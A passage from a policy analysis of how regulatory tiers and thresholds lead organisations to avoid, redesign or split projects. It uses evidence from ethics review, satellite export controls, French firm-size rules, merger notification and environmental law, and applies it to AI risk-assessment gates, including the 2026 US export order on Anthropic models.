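No one knows how much harm review prevents, either. Bledsoe and colleagues knew of no credible assessment of whether it protects people, and noted that there is no comparable system without boards to measure it against. Without a mitigation share for each level, we can't calculate how much avoidance would be too much. The surveys make it reasonable to believe that some researchers avoid boards because of the burden. The only usable figure for outright refusal to submit is Wynn's 4%, from a sample in which unhappy people were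 probably overrepresented.

### After the Common Rule widened the exemptions

If strictness drives researchers away, loosening the rules should bring some of them back. Federal agencies issued a revised Common Rule in January 2017, and it took effect two years later. The revised rule raised the number of exempt categories from six to eight, according to the University of Oregon's *Exempt Review Changes*, and one of the new ones covers harmless behavioural experiments. For some exempt studies, the rule requires only a "limited" review, which the Association for Psychological Science's *Revision to the Common Rule* describes as a check on the privacy safeguards for information that could identify people.

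The agencies had first proposed to exclude some activities from the rules entirely. *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* says they dropped the idea because commenters asked who would decide that an exclusion applied and how anyone would document it. The agencies expanded the exempt level instead. The choice matters for avoidance because researchers never have to submit an excluded study for assessment, whereas somebody still has to decide that an exempt study is exempt.

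In practice, the researcher usually doesn't decide whether a study is exempt. Young, writing in the trade press, notes that each institution has to settle who makes the decision. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences told its researchers in *New exempt status review policy generally good news for study teams* that exempt studies would still need a submission to the board. At Carthage College, a small college in Wisconsin, the chair usually decides from the standard application form, as before the revision, according to the college's *Overview of Revised Exemption Categories*.

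National figures suggest that such places are typical. In 2021 the median academic institution accredited by AAHRPP made 290 exemption decisions, which took a median of 12 days. The revision therefore moved studies into a lighter level, but most of them still had to wait for a decision. Going by the medians, a study that moves from expedited to exempt saves about ten days, plus whatever duties the exemption removes.

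Institutions have a good reason to keep checking whether studies are exempt. *Suggestions for improving exempt determinations by IRBs* reports that staff at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia saw investigators apply for expedited review when their studies could have been exempt, and for exemption when their studies needed expedited review. If researchers classified their own studies, nobody would catch the second mistake.

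The revision also required most federally funded studies at several American sites to use a single board, which should have prevented repeated reviews like the eight extra ones of the substance-abuse study. The results are disputed. IFP describes a trial of flu vaccines for heart patients in which sites that handed review to a central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days at the others. But the sites using the central board also reported higher initial costs, and some still carried out parts of their own review. *Responses to Commentaries on "Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It"*, a July 2026 contribution to a debate about ethics review, argues that the revision failed. It cites an investigation's finding that the mandate had often "shifted or even increased burden rather than reduced it", but its selection of studies may be one-sided.

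Nobody seems to have surveyed avoidance comparably before and after the change, so the best chance so far to learn whether a lighter tier brings people back to assessment has gone largely unused. Even the volume of exempt work is hard to compare, because the accreditor's figures for 2009, reported in *Data driven*, cover organisations of all kinds, most of them small.

### What carries over to AI gates

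The imbalance in blame should also arise wherever someone other than the developer chooses the risk tier. A company office that approves software for staff will hear about it if a recruiting tool leaks applicants' data, but it may never hear about the weeks recruiters lost waiting for a harmless tool. This reasoning applies less well to the EU AI Act, because providers of Annex III systems classify their own systems and benefit from a lower-risk classification.

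A provider that claims one of the AI Act's Article 6(3) exceptions must still write an assessment and register the system, much as an exempt researcher must still fill in the form. If part of what people avoid is the application itself, moving more systems into the light tier will reduce avoidance less than a regulator might hope. This is an inference from how institutions handled exempt research, since nobody has measured the effect for AI.

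Academic researchers depend on approval far more than most AI developers do. A researcher's employer runs the ethics review, funders withhold money until the board approves the study, and most prominent medical journals require IRB approval. A firm selling a hiring tool may face similar questions from its customers, but an agency that builds one for its own recruiters has nobody comparable to satisfy. Avoidance could therefore be more common in AI than the low figure for ethnographers suggests.

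Commercial stakes could make companies either more or less likely than researchers to avoid assessment. Three extra weeks in review rarely ruin an academic project but might let a competitor reach the market first. But a large company, unlike an anthropology student, can hire people to handle the paperwork, and it has more to lose from a fine or a scandal.

A small share of developers avoiding assessment could also do far more damage than the same share of ethnographers avoiding review. An interview study that skips review endangers the people interviewed, perhaps a few dozen, while a faulty hiring tool can reject thousands of applicants before anyone notices. Keith-Spiegel's reassuring guess may also be wrong for AI. In medicine, the riskiest studies tend to be the most visible because they involve hospitals, drugs and patients who can complain, but a rejected job applicant usually doesn't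 know that a program read the application, let alone that nobody had assessed the program.

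## Abandoning or redesigning products: evidence from export controls

An academic who wants to avoid ethics review usually has to drop a study or hide it. A manufacturer that dislikes an export rule has more choices, because it can turn down the sale or redesign the product, and its customers can buy from another country. American export controls are useful evidence about these responses because they sort products into a stricter and a lighter tier, and the government has twice surveyed the space companies that have to comply.

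The stricter tier is the United States Munitions List, which covers military items and which the State Department enforces through the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The lighter tier is the Commerce Control List, which covers *dual-use* items, those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department enforces it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

The lists differ most in how they treat parts. The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) explains that a foreign company needs a further American licence to re-export any product containing even a minor part from the military list. Under the dual-use rules, the company can normally re-export without this licence if controlled American parts make up less than 25% of the product's value. Foreign manufacturers therefore have a strong reason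 to avoid all parts from the military list.

### Why doubt points to the military list

Exporters normally classify their own products. Mondaq's *Export Jurisdiction and Classification Quick Reference Guide* tells them to check the military list first, and the dual-use list only if the military one does not apply. This can be difficult, and *Decision Tree Tools for Self-Classification*, from Florida International University's compliance office, calls the regulations "ambiguous, internally inconsistent". ICPA's *Commodity Jurisdiction*, a set of training slides for exporters, includes quiz questions about an off-the-shelf operating system modified for army staff and a computer power supply with 5% of its sales to the military.

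An exporter in doubt can ask the State Department for an official ruling, called a commodity jurisdiction determination. The ruling decides only which agency licenses the product and doesn't authorise any export, according to *Commodity Jurisdiction*, a guide from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Export Law Blog notes that the exporter needs a licence while the request is pending, and the ICPA slides advise treating the product as a military item until the answer arrives. The slides add that rulings are binding and that statements in a request can be criminal. An exporter who requests a ruling therefore starts in the stricter tier and may have to stay there.

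Penalties push companies to treat doubtful products as military, though no rule says they are. A company that wrongly treats a military product as dual-use may commit an offence by exporting it without the right licence, whereas a company that makes the opposite mistake loses time, money and perhaps the sale. The Department of State expects companies to classify their own products, but tells them it is to their advantage to request a ruling when in doubt.

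Some companies turn down a sale rather than ask for a ruling or apply for a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) describes a large company that had the chance to sell magnets to a Canadian maker of satellite products. The customer said the magnets were not controlled, but the company found the rules hard to decipher, "took a conservative view at our own loss" and refused the sale. The refusal was lawful, and it meant that no official considered whether the magnets posed a risk.

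### Satellites on the military list

Commercial communications satellites were on the military list until 1996, when the government moved them to the dual-use list to relax controls. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) describes how they returned to the military list. After a Chinese rocket failed while carrying an American-built satellite, engineers from the manufacturers Loral and Hughes reviewed China's analysis of the accident and suggested other possible causes. The Defense Department believed the engineers had very likely led China to the true fault, and concluded that the companies had committed a serious violation by providing a defence service without a licence.

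Congress responded by putting all commercial satellites and related equipment back on the military list from 15 March 1999 and taking away the president's power to remove them. This went further than a stricter default, because Congress set the tier for the whole class by law, and evidence about a particular satellite could not change it.

In 2012 the Departments of Defense and State concluded that many of the satellites on the military export list did not belong there. They found that communications satellites without classified components, and imaging satellites below certain performance thresholds, contained no technology that was unique to the military or critical to its advantage. Over-classification is usually hard to prove, but in this case the two departments responsible for the military list acknowledged it.

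### Satellites without American parts

Foreign manufacturers advertised satellites and components as "ITAR-free", meaning that they contained nothing from the American military list and so avoided American export rules. For its 2007 study, the Air Force Research Laboratory used a mandatory Commerce Department survey, which 202 of 274 space companies and business units completed. Over a third reported that ITAR-free products had affected them. The laboratory also describes how the makers of a European star tracker, an instrument that works out a satellite's orientation from the stars, redesigned it to replace American components with French ones.

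The surveyed companies complained more often about delays than about refusals. The State Department turned down only about 1% of their licence applications between 2003 and 2006, yet 16% of the companies said they had decided not to apply in future. An agreement that lets an American company discuss technical details with a foreign customer took an average of 52 days to obtain in 2003 and 106 days in 2006, and a company could not take part in bidding until it had one.

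Small companies bore a heavier burden. Compliance cost the main contractors about 1% of their foreign sales, but usually 6% to 8% for suppliers of simpler parts and materials. A working group at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion in its 2008 study, *Health of the U.S. Space Industrial Base*. The group found that export controls hit second- and third-tier suppliers especially hard because they rely on exports to help cover their research costs, according to *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business* in Military & Aerospace Electronics. The study drew on a survey of more than 200 companies, probably the same one the Air Force used, so the two studies may not be independent.

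The Bureau of Industry and Security later asked a much larger group, 3,780 companies, universities and other organisations, what they had done in response to export controls. One organisation could give several answers:

| Response | Organisations | Share of all 3,780 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided exporting products subject to the ITAR | 336 | 8.9% |
| Avoided exporting products subject to the EAR | 201 | 5.3% |
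| Changed research and development spending | 100 | 2.6% |
| Abandoned or altered a line of business | 83 | 2.2% |
| Moved production or research abroad | 19 | 0.5% |

Only 995 of the organisations had used the export control system for space products in the previous four years, and many of the others may have had nothing to export, so avoidance was probably more common among organisations with something to sell abroad than the percentages suggest. But the explanations came from the organisations themselves, many of which stood to gain from looser rules. Some also misunderstood the rules, since 27 of those that avoided EAR exports mentioned the ITAR in their explanations.

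The lighter list also drove some companies away, for similar reasons. Some feared penalties for accidental violations. Others assumed they would not get a licence, and one said it usually sent a potential customer elsewhere if the sale was likely to need a licence. As with exempt studies that still need a form, a lighter tier may not bring such companies back.

One large company chose components for its new designs so that fewer would be subject to the ITAR. Another, with a foreign parent, developed a non-American circuit for a product made in France. Neither change necessarily made the finished product less useful to a foreign army. A satellite with a French circuit in place of an American one can do the same things as before, unlike a hiring tool without its ranking function. Redesigning a product to avoid the stricter tier therefore reduces harm only if the feature that triggers that tier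 is also the one that causes the harm.

Some of these redesigns worked directly against the purpose of the rule. Congress had acted because of a launch in China. *The First Barrier*, by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes a satellite for the European operator Eutelsat that was built without American components and due for launch on a Chinese rocket in 2010. China's bid was as much as 40% below those of Western competitors. Leaving out American parts thus let Eutelsat choose a cheaper launch that the ITAR would have blocked.

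### How much of the decline the controls caused

American manufacturers earned 63% of the world's satellite manufacturing revenue in 1996–98, 52% in 1999–2001 and 42% in 2002–06, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Critics of the military list often cite this decline, but other things changed in the same years.

One was a slump in telecoms. In the late 1990s, American companies built most of the satellites for new low-orbit telephone networks such as Iridium and Globalstar, and that work ended once the networks were in place. This lowered the American share because the lost business was mainly American, whereas a slump that hit all manufacturers equally would have left shares unchanged. World revenue stayed near $10 billion a year throughout. The American share of all commercial communications satellites launched fell by 19 percentage points, from 84% in 1994–98 to 65% in 2002–06.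 Among satellites in geostationary orbit, which excludes the low-orbit networks, it fell by 10 points, from 72% to 62%.

The timing also weakens the case against the military list. A satellite takes several years to get from order to launch, so customers had ordered many of those launched in 1999–2001 before the rules changed. But American companies had already lost six of the ten points in that period. Commercial satellites were also on the military list before 1996, and American companies led the market then. The list alone can't have driven customers away. They also needed a good alternative, which European manufacturers increasingly offered.

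European industrial policy helped create that alternative. European governments invested directly in their satellite manufacturers, which introduced three new satellite models in five years, while American manufacturers had introduced none since 1999. "Buy European" policies were the most common write-in answer to a survey question about what made foreign products competitive. But industrial policy and export controls are hard to separate, because American companies said the European Space Agency was funding some competing products to avoid the ITAR.

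The companies estimated that ITAR licensing lost them $588 million a year in sales between 2003 and 2006. American satellite manufacturing revenue was about $2.4 billion a year lower in 2002–06 than in 1996–98, so licensing would explain at most a quarter of the fall even if every lost sale had been a satellite. The companies' estimate could be too low because it leaves out customers who never asked for a quote. The manufacturers' trade association, which was campaigning for reform, put the loss at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year (SpaceWar, *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components*, 2012).

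The best evidence that the controls mattered is that several countries required ITAR-free products in their requests for bids, which neither a telecoms slump nor a cheaper European satellite can explain. The military list probably sped up a decline that also had other causes, but nobody has precisely measured how much it contributed.

### What the controls protected

The rules were also meant to protect national security. In 2012, the Departments of Defense and State acknowledged that even ordinary commercial satellites could give a country with little experience in space its first military communications, imagery or jamming equipment. They thought conversations between engineers could be more dangerous than the hardware, because an expert can explain what a buyer might never learn by taking a satellite apart. They singled out China for actively trying to acquire American space technology.

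A low refusal rate does not prove that the list was useless either. In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries and approved 95.7% of them without added conditions. But companies had little reason to apply for sales to China that they knew the government would refuse, so the list may have prevented the most dangerous exports without raising the refusal rate.

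But the departments also found that the law directed effort to the wrong places. The government had to monitor the satellite's journey to a foreign launch site, and the manufacturer had to guard the empty table that had held it in Russia, but no one was required to monitor discussions between American and Russian engineers about modifying a Russian engine for an American rocket. The departments also warned that when foreign customers stop buying American parts, the United States loses sight of what those countries are building in space. Part of the harm is therefore hidden, because the government loses information about the same projects that stopped using American parts.

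The departments responded by loosening the tier for friendly countries and keeping it strict for China. Licence applications for China would still face a presumption of refusal, and the 25% allowance would not apply. A European satellite with a single specially designed American connector would therefore still need American permission to go there.

### After the 2014 reform

In early 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to reclassify satellites. In 2014, the government moved most commercial satellites to the dual-use list, along with thousands of types of parts. Satellites with purely military or intelligence functions stayed on the military list, as did 16 critical technologies.

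The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the reform to help exporters. It counted 1,941 surveyed organisations with products or services that the reform might affect, 1,288 of which were not using the export control system. The expected benefit was a forecast, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey to see how many began exporting.

Market share would be a poor substitute for that survey because SpaceX has since built thousands of satellites for its Starlink network, which would have raised American output under either list. The reform may also have come too late to reverse some decisions. A European company that has paid to develop its own component has little reason to return to an American supplier, particularly if Congress might change the rules again. If so, a few years of over-classification can lead companies to avoid American suppliers for much longer, though this is an inference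 from how the companies described their choices.

### Cutting more trade than the rule requires

Some companies continue to operate under the rule but cut sales that it allows. The Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies that American exporters can't freely supply. Exporters need a licence to supply companies on its main list, the Entity List, and the department usually refuses. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses supply-chain data to identify the American suppliers of listed Chinese companies. It compares them with other exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

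The suppliers stopped selling to the listed companies, as the government intended. They also ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and formed 60–68% fewer new ones with Chinese customers. They did not make up for this by finding customers at home or in friendly countries.

Crosignani and colleagues suggest two explanations. A supplier can be liable if its customer resells controlled goods to a listed company, so it may drop any customer that might do so. Suppliers may also have taken the listing as a sign that more controls were coming. The data can't distinguish fear of the existing rule from ordinary planning for the next one. The records of business relationships also come from sources such as company filings, press releases and news reports, so a supplier that only stopped mentioning its Chinese customers could appear to have dropped them.

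The suppliers' shares fell about 2.5% relative to what market movements would predict, a total loss of $130 billion. The listed companies found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more.

Evidence from the United States is similar. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (Basker and Kamal, 2026) uses records of individual export transactions to study the 2014 American restrictions on exports to Russia. Affected companies sold less of the restricted goods to Russia, but also exported less of other products and less to other destinations. The wider decline could reflect excess caution, or the companies may have become less able to export after losing a market.

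Other studies find less damage. Ito and Kucheryavyy compared American exports of controlled products to China and to other countries between 2017 and 2021, and found no relative fall in exports to China. *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, a CSIS study of 30 leading chip companies, found no substantial evidence that the controls had harmed innovation. These results do not contradict the New York study, since some suppliers can drop customers without total trade in a product falling. They suggest that excess caution need not shrink a whole industry.

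Excess caution can also be useful. If an unlisted customer would have resold the goods to a listed one, a company that dropped that customer made the rule more effective. A contributor to CSIS's *Back & Forth 5* argues that lost sales matter less than the relative position of American and foreign companies, and that controls must also block foreign sources to be effective. On this view, the mistake in the satellite case was controlling American products when buyers could get equivalents from Europe.

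### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

The US government first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model on 12 June 2026, according to Lawfare. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before letting foreign nationals use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Just Security reports that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably determine users' nationalities.

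Americans therefore lost access even though the order did not apply to them. The effect was similar when suppliers dropped unlisted Chinese customers, but those suppliers were being overly cautious, whereas Anthropic had a practical reason. When a rule depends on a trait that a company cannot observe, the company will end up applying it to far more people than the rule covers.

The government had imposed the controls after Amazon reported a way around the models' safeguards. A senior White House official called export controls a "last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House’s export controls on Anthropic*. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked for the restrictions to be lifted. About two weeks later, the Commerce Department let a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos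 5 without a licence, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Both models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

A satellite manufacturer can look up its product on a list and request a ruling if the answer is unclear, but Anthropic had no such list. The Harvard Law Review explains that a Biden-era rule would have created an entry for model weights, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. The Commerce Department instead told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence, using a power it had previously applied to narrower cases. A developer that learns its tier by letter after release has no way to choose the right tier beforehand.

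The US also has a voluntary framework, set up by an executive order in June 2026, under which developers give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, argues that the action against Anthropic amounts to mandatory licensing. Lawfare's October analysis also describes a licensing system in practice. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a few organisations vetted by the government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the administration had pressured it to do so. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

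This combination probably rewards early cooperation, but that is an inference, since the order lasted less than three weeks and nobody has measured how developers responded. A company that shows its model to officials and accepts a limited release is less likely to lose a product that customers already depend on. The threat of an order could therefore *raise* the share of projects that go through the voluntary gate, at least among American companies with a lot to lose.

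The order also gives developers weaker reasons to leave. A company might keep its best model for internal use, although the exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees suggests the order covered internal use too. Foreign customers might choose models from elsewhere, as satellite buyers did. Stratfor forecasts that the restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign sales.

Whether a developer could avoid export controls by redesigning a model depends on what the government thinks it is controlling. Lawfare lists the model's weights and the dangerous content it can produce among the possibilities. If the government is controlling dangerous content, a developer could escape the control by reliably blocking that content, which would also reduce the risk. But better safeguards would not change the model's tier if the weights are what is controlled, so a developer would have less reason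 to build them.

### China's draft list

China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers running restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. The ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

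The Commerce Department's order cut off foreigners who used Anthropic's models over the internet. Under the Chinese draft, a company could keep serving foreigners that way but would need permission to install a restricted model abroad. The draft therefore appears to reward companies for keeping their models on servers in China, where they can still monitor use and withdraw access.

The exemption for public technology works in the opposite direction. The satellite evidence supports it, because controlling something that buyers can already get elsewhere does little except burden the seller. But a developer can choose to make its technology public, which a satellite manufacturer can't do with a satellite. If the final rule keeps the exemption without a fixed cut-off date, a developer could lawfully avoid a control by publishing a model's weights early. The release could not be undone if the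 model later proved dangerous.

For now, this is only a possible incentive. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect, so the government may learn of some exports before they happen. Chinese companies were publishing model weights for commercial reasons long before the draft, so an increase after October would not by itself show that they were avoiding the list.

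## Splitting projects to stay below a threshold

The companies that designed American parts out of their satellites changed the product to get a lighter tier. A developer may also be able to get one without changing what the product does, by *splitting* the project into parts that each fall below a threshold or outside a strict category, although the whole would not. If the staffing agency divided its ranking tool into two programs, applicants would face the same ranking as before.

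Programmers divide software into modules because small parts are easier to test, repair and reuse. If the agency would have built its CV reader as a separate program without the rule, the split is honest modular design. Splitting also differs from shrinking, where the developer reduces both the possible harm and the benefit by doing less, for instance by serving fewer employers. Splitting changes neither. The agency's motive for splitting its tool makes no difference to applicants, but it matters for judging a stricter default, because only the splits that the rule causes are part of its hidden cost.

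### Why cases pile up below a cut-off

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm takes on new duties costing €30,000 a year when it hires its 50th employee. Each extra employee adds €5,000 to yearly profit, before the cost of the duties, until the firm reaches its ideal size. A firm whose ideal size is 53 stays at 49, because growing would add only €20,000 and the duties would cost more than that. A firm whose ideal size is 60 grows, because the extra €55,000 more than covers the duties. Firms that would have had between 50 and 54 employees all stop at 49, so a chart of firm sizes shows a spike at 49 and a gap just above it.

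Economists call this pile-up *bunching*. To measure it, they count the cases in narrow size bands and use the overall pattern to estimate how many each band would hold without the cut-off. An excess just below the cut-off and a shortage just above it suggest that cases have moved from one side to the other. If the excess also moves when the cut-off changes from year to year, a preference for round numbers is a less likely explanation.

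A spike at 49 employees can have several causes. One firm may have stopped hiring, another may have moved some of its staff to a second company, and a third may have deliberately miscounted. The chart looks the same in each case, so researchers need a second source of data to tell them apart. Splitting may not produce a spike at all, because a firm with 80 employees can become two firms with 40 each, neither of them near the threshold.

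### French firms with 49 employees

The best-known example of bunching comes from France, where a firm with 50 employees must, among other duties, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee and share profits with its staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used tax records covering all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and concentrated on manufacturers. They found a spike in the number of firms with 49 employees and a sharp drop at 50. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% had the same number two years running, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52.

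They estimated from the shape of the whole distribution that the duties act like a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the resulting loss at about 3.4% of GDP if French wages adjust only partly, or 1.3% if wages can fall freely.

Splitting explains at most part of this pattern. Garicano and colleagues found the same break at 50 among firms that belong to no larger group. The break became less pronounced when they counted each group's subsidiaries as one firm, so some groups may have divided themselves. But widespread splitting would probably have caused a wave of new firms just below the threshold, and they found no such wave.

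They also doubted that misreporting was a major factor, since employers who lie to the authorities risk heavy fines and prison. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, checked this with payroll data. On the tax form, employers report the average number of employees at the end of each quarter. When the researchers calculated the same average from social security records, which list each employee and are hard to falsify, the spike at 49 disappeared.

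The share of firms that under-reported their number of employees rose from about 50% to 70% around the threshold. Firms with 50 employees were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, bringing the declared number to exactly 49. Honest counting errors would not follow that pattern. Firms faced no tax penalty for declaring a false number on the tax form. The declared number was often the only public information about a firm's size, so a union looking for firms without a works council had to rely on it. The share of firms with a works council jumped from around 25% to 60% when the *declared* number passed 49.

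This weakens the claim that the duties keep firms small. In a longer paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022) also followed firms over time and concluded that the threshold may have only limited effects on their growth. Garicano and colleagues have a partial answer. They got similar cost estimates from payroll data, because their method depends mainly on the number of firms at all sizes above 50 and less on the spike. They also found that employees in firms just below the threshold worked about 3.6% more hours a year, as they would if those firms were avoiding new hires. Some firms probably did hold back, but most of the spike seems to come from employers under-reporting their size on a form.

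The French threshold is costly, but it isn't an example of over-classification. The law does not treat a firm with 50 employees as more dangerous than one with 49, so it cannot misjudge the risk of either. The French case is still relevant to an AI gate because when developers report the number that decides their tier, a cluster below the threshold may be poor evidence of what they have built.

### Mergers just below the reporting threshold

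American merger rules are closer to a risk gate, because they use the size of a deal as a proxy for the harm it might do. Companies planning a merger above a certain value must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, which have up to 30 days for a first review. The threshold was $50 million in 2001 and now changes every year.

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, examined 19,886 acquisitions announced between 2001 and early 2020, and compared the number of deals on either side of the line with what a smooth pattern would predict:

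| Band of $2.5 million | Expected deals | Actual deals |
|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 121 | 176 |
| Just above the threshold | 141 | 96 |

*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021), the researchers' own summary, adds that the cluster moved each year with the threshold. Coincidence is unlikely, because the cluster also did not appear at the following year's threshold or in industries that never have to notify, such as hotels.

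The companies in this cluster priced their deals differently instead of dividing them, and the buyer still got the whole company. Deals just below the threshold more often included payments that depended on later results and gave the seller's chief executive a job or other tie to the buyer afterwards. Buyers of private companies also paid lower premiums.

The 55 excess deals are only about 0.3% of the sample, but the excess came mainly from buyers acquiring rivals in their own industry. It was more pronounced when both companies were in the same area or the industry had few competitors. Kepler and colleagues estimate that reviewing these deals would have increased in-depth investigations by 4% to 6%. After mergers between rivals just below the threshold, average profit margins in the industry rose by 1.1 percentage points more than after similar mergers just above it. The evidence on consumer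 prices is much weaker because it comes from only three acquisitions.

This is some of the best available evidence on which projects avoid strict review. It should worry regulators, because a strict tier can lose its benefit if even a few dangerous projects avoid it.

The count could also be too low because it leaves out deals whose value was never published. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann examined American mergers completed between 1994 and 2011, and almost 60% of them had no published value. But Wollmann found no cluster among companies that run kidney dialysis centres, and attributed this to the legal risk of deliberate avoidance. Under federal rules, companies must disregard any device they use to avoid notification and judge the deal by its substance. The cluster in other industries suggests that a rule that depends on motive does not stop everyone, perhaps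 because motives are hard to prove.

Deals can fall below a threshold without any manipulation because of what it measures. One part of the American test uses the book value of the target's assets, but accounting standards exclude most intangible assets, such as know-how developed in-house, from that value. Kepler, McClure and Stewart (2024), in *Competition Enforcement and Accounting for Intangible Capital*, find that thousands of acquisitions therefore go unreported. An AI gate that measured a system's size or price could similarly miss a small program that greatly affects people's lives.

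### Mergers that became exempt

The strongest evidence on merger thresholds comes from a congressional amendment that raised the reporting threshold in 2001 from $10–15 million to $50 million. The number of notifications fell by 70%. Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that still had to be reported, before and after the change. Among the newly exempt deals, investigations fell to almost zero and mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann found no such rise among deals above the new threshold, or among newly exempt mergers between companies in different industries.

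The companies didn't have to split or reprice any mergers. They made more of the mergers they no longer had to report, which suggests that the old rule had been deterring such mergers. If the deterred mergers would have hurt customers, the old rule had been working well, and this would be a case of under-classification caused by setting the threshold too high.

Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, points out that the data cannot separate harmful mergers from useful ones. Wollmann counted two companies as competitors if they shared an industry code, but such codes are often far broader than a real market. Companies may also have bought more small rivals because these deals had become cheaper and more predictable. The authorities blocked only about 13 mergers a year before the change and 9 a year afterwards, so a change in that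 number would be hard to detect.

Wollmann's later work on dialysis answers much of this criticism for one industry. His summary for Microeconomic Insights, *How to Get Away with Merger*, covers about 4,000 changes of ownership at dialysis centres between 1996 and 2017, around half of them exempt. Patients attend a centre near home, so a deal worth a few million dollars can leave a town with no competition. After exempt acquisitions that greatly increased local concentration, patients' survival rate fell 2 percentage points from 86%, and the hospitalisation rate rose 4 points from 64%.

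Wollmann estimates that requiring notification of every dialysis merger would have produced about $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the authorities $10 million. The benefit figure comes from a model of how companies and patients would have behaved, and the cost figure leaves out what companies would have spent on paperwork. But that spending would have to be enormous to reverse the result. A stricter rule for small dialysis deals would very probably have been worthwhile, even if companies had also had to report some harmless acquisitions.

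### Environmental review

Project splitting is a familiar problem in environmental law. Large projects need an assessment of their environmental effects before construction and small ones often do not, so a developer may gain by presenting one large project as several small ones. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered Irish rules that required an assessment for peat extraction only above 50 hectares. No peat project had ever been assessed, although mechanised digging was steadily destroying valuable bogs. The court held that a member state must consider a site's nature and location as well as a project's size when setting thresholds, and must make sure that developers cannot defeat the law's purpose by splitting projects.

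The court did not need to show that anyone had split a project on purpose. Many small operators working near each other can destroy a bog as thoroughly as one large operator with many permits. The court repeated that authorities must consider the cumulative effect in a 2008 case, in which Madrid had divided the rebuilding of its M-30 ring road into separate projects.

American courts have often asked whether the parts of a split project make sense on their own. In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service had assessed a logging road separately from the timber sales it was meant to serve. A federal appeals court required a single assessment of both because the sales could not go ahead without the road, and the government would not have built the road without the sales.

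Court cases show that public bodies and companies do divide projects, but not how often they do it or how much environmental damage results. The cases also involve under-classification rather than over-classification. The judges thought the whole project belonged in the stricter tier, and that dividing it had put the parts in a tier that was too lenient.

### How much protection splitting removes

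A split project may still go through the light tier, so splitting can harm the public less than bypassing the gate. In the running example, the 100 doubtful projects have a total cost of 600 units in the strict tier and 800 in the light tier. Suppose a random share of developers split their projects into two light-tier parts, each with a burden of 1 unit. If the light tier's safeguards work as well on the parts as on whole projects, they still prevent 30% of the harm. The stricter default then cannot lead to more harm than a light default, even if every developer splits. But its total cost is no longer lower once two-thirds of developers split, or sooner if splitting is itself expensive.

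The result is worse if the parts are dangerous only in combination, because each part then looks harmless and the light tier's safeguards prevent no harm. The advantage in total cost disappears once a third of the projects have split, and the reduction in harm disappears once 62.5% have. These shares are the same as when projects leave the gate. This case is probably closer to the EU AI Act, whose lightest tier imposes almost no duties.

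A high number of submissions can also hide splitting. If 20 of the 100 developers split their projects in two, the gate receives 120 submissions, and a regulator who counts them may conclude that more developers are taking part.

### What an AI gate classifies

Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, expect companies to look for lawful ways to avoid the AI Act but found little documentation of this so far. How much room companies have to split a project depends on what the gate treats as one case. It could classify a model, a component, a use or a whole workflow, and each option would change what it assesses in the staffing agency's tool.

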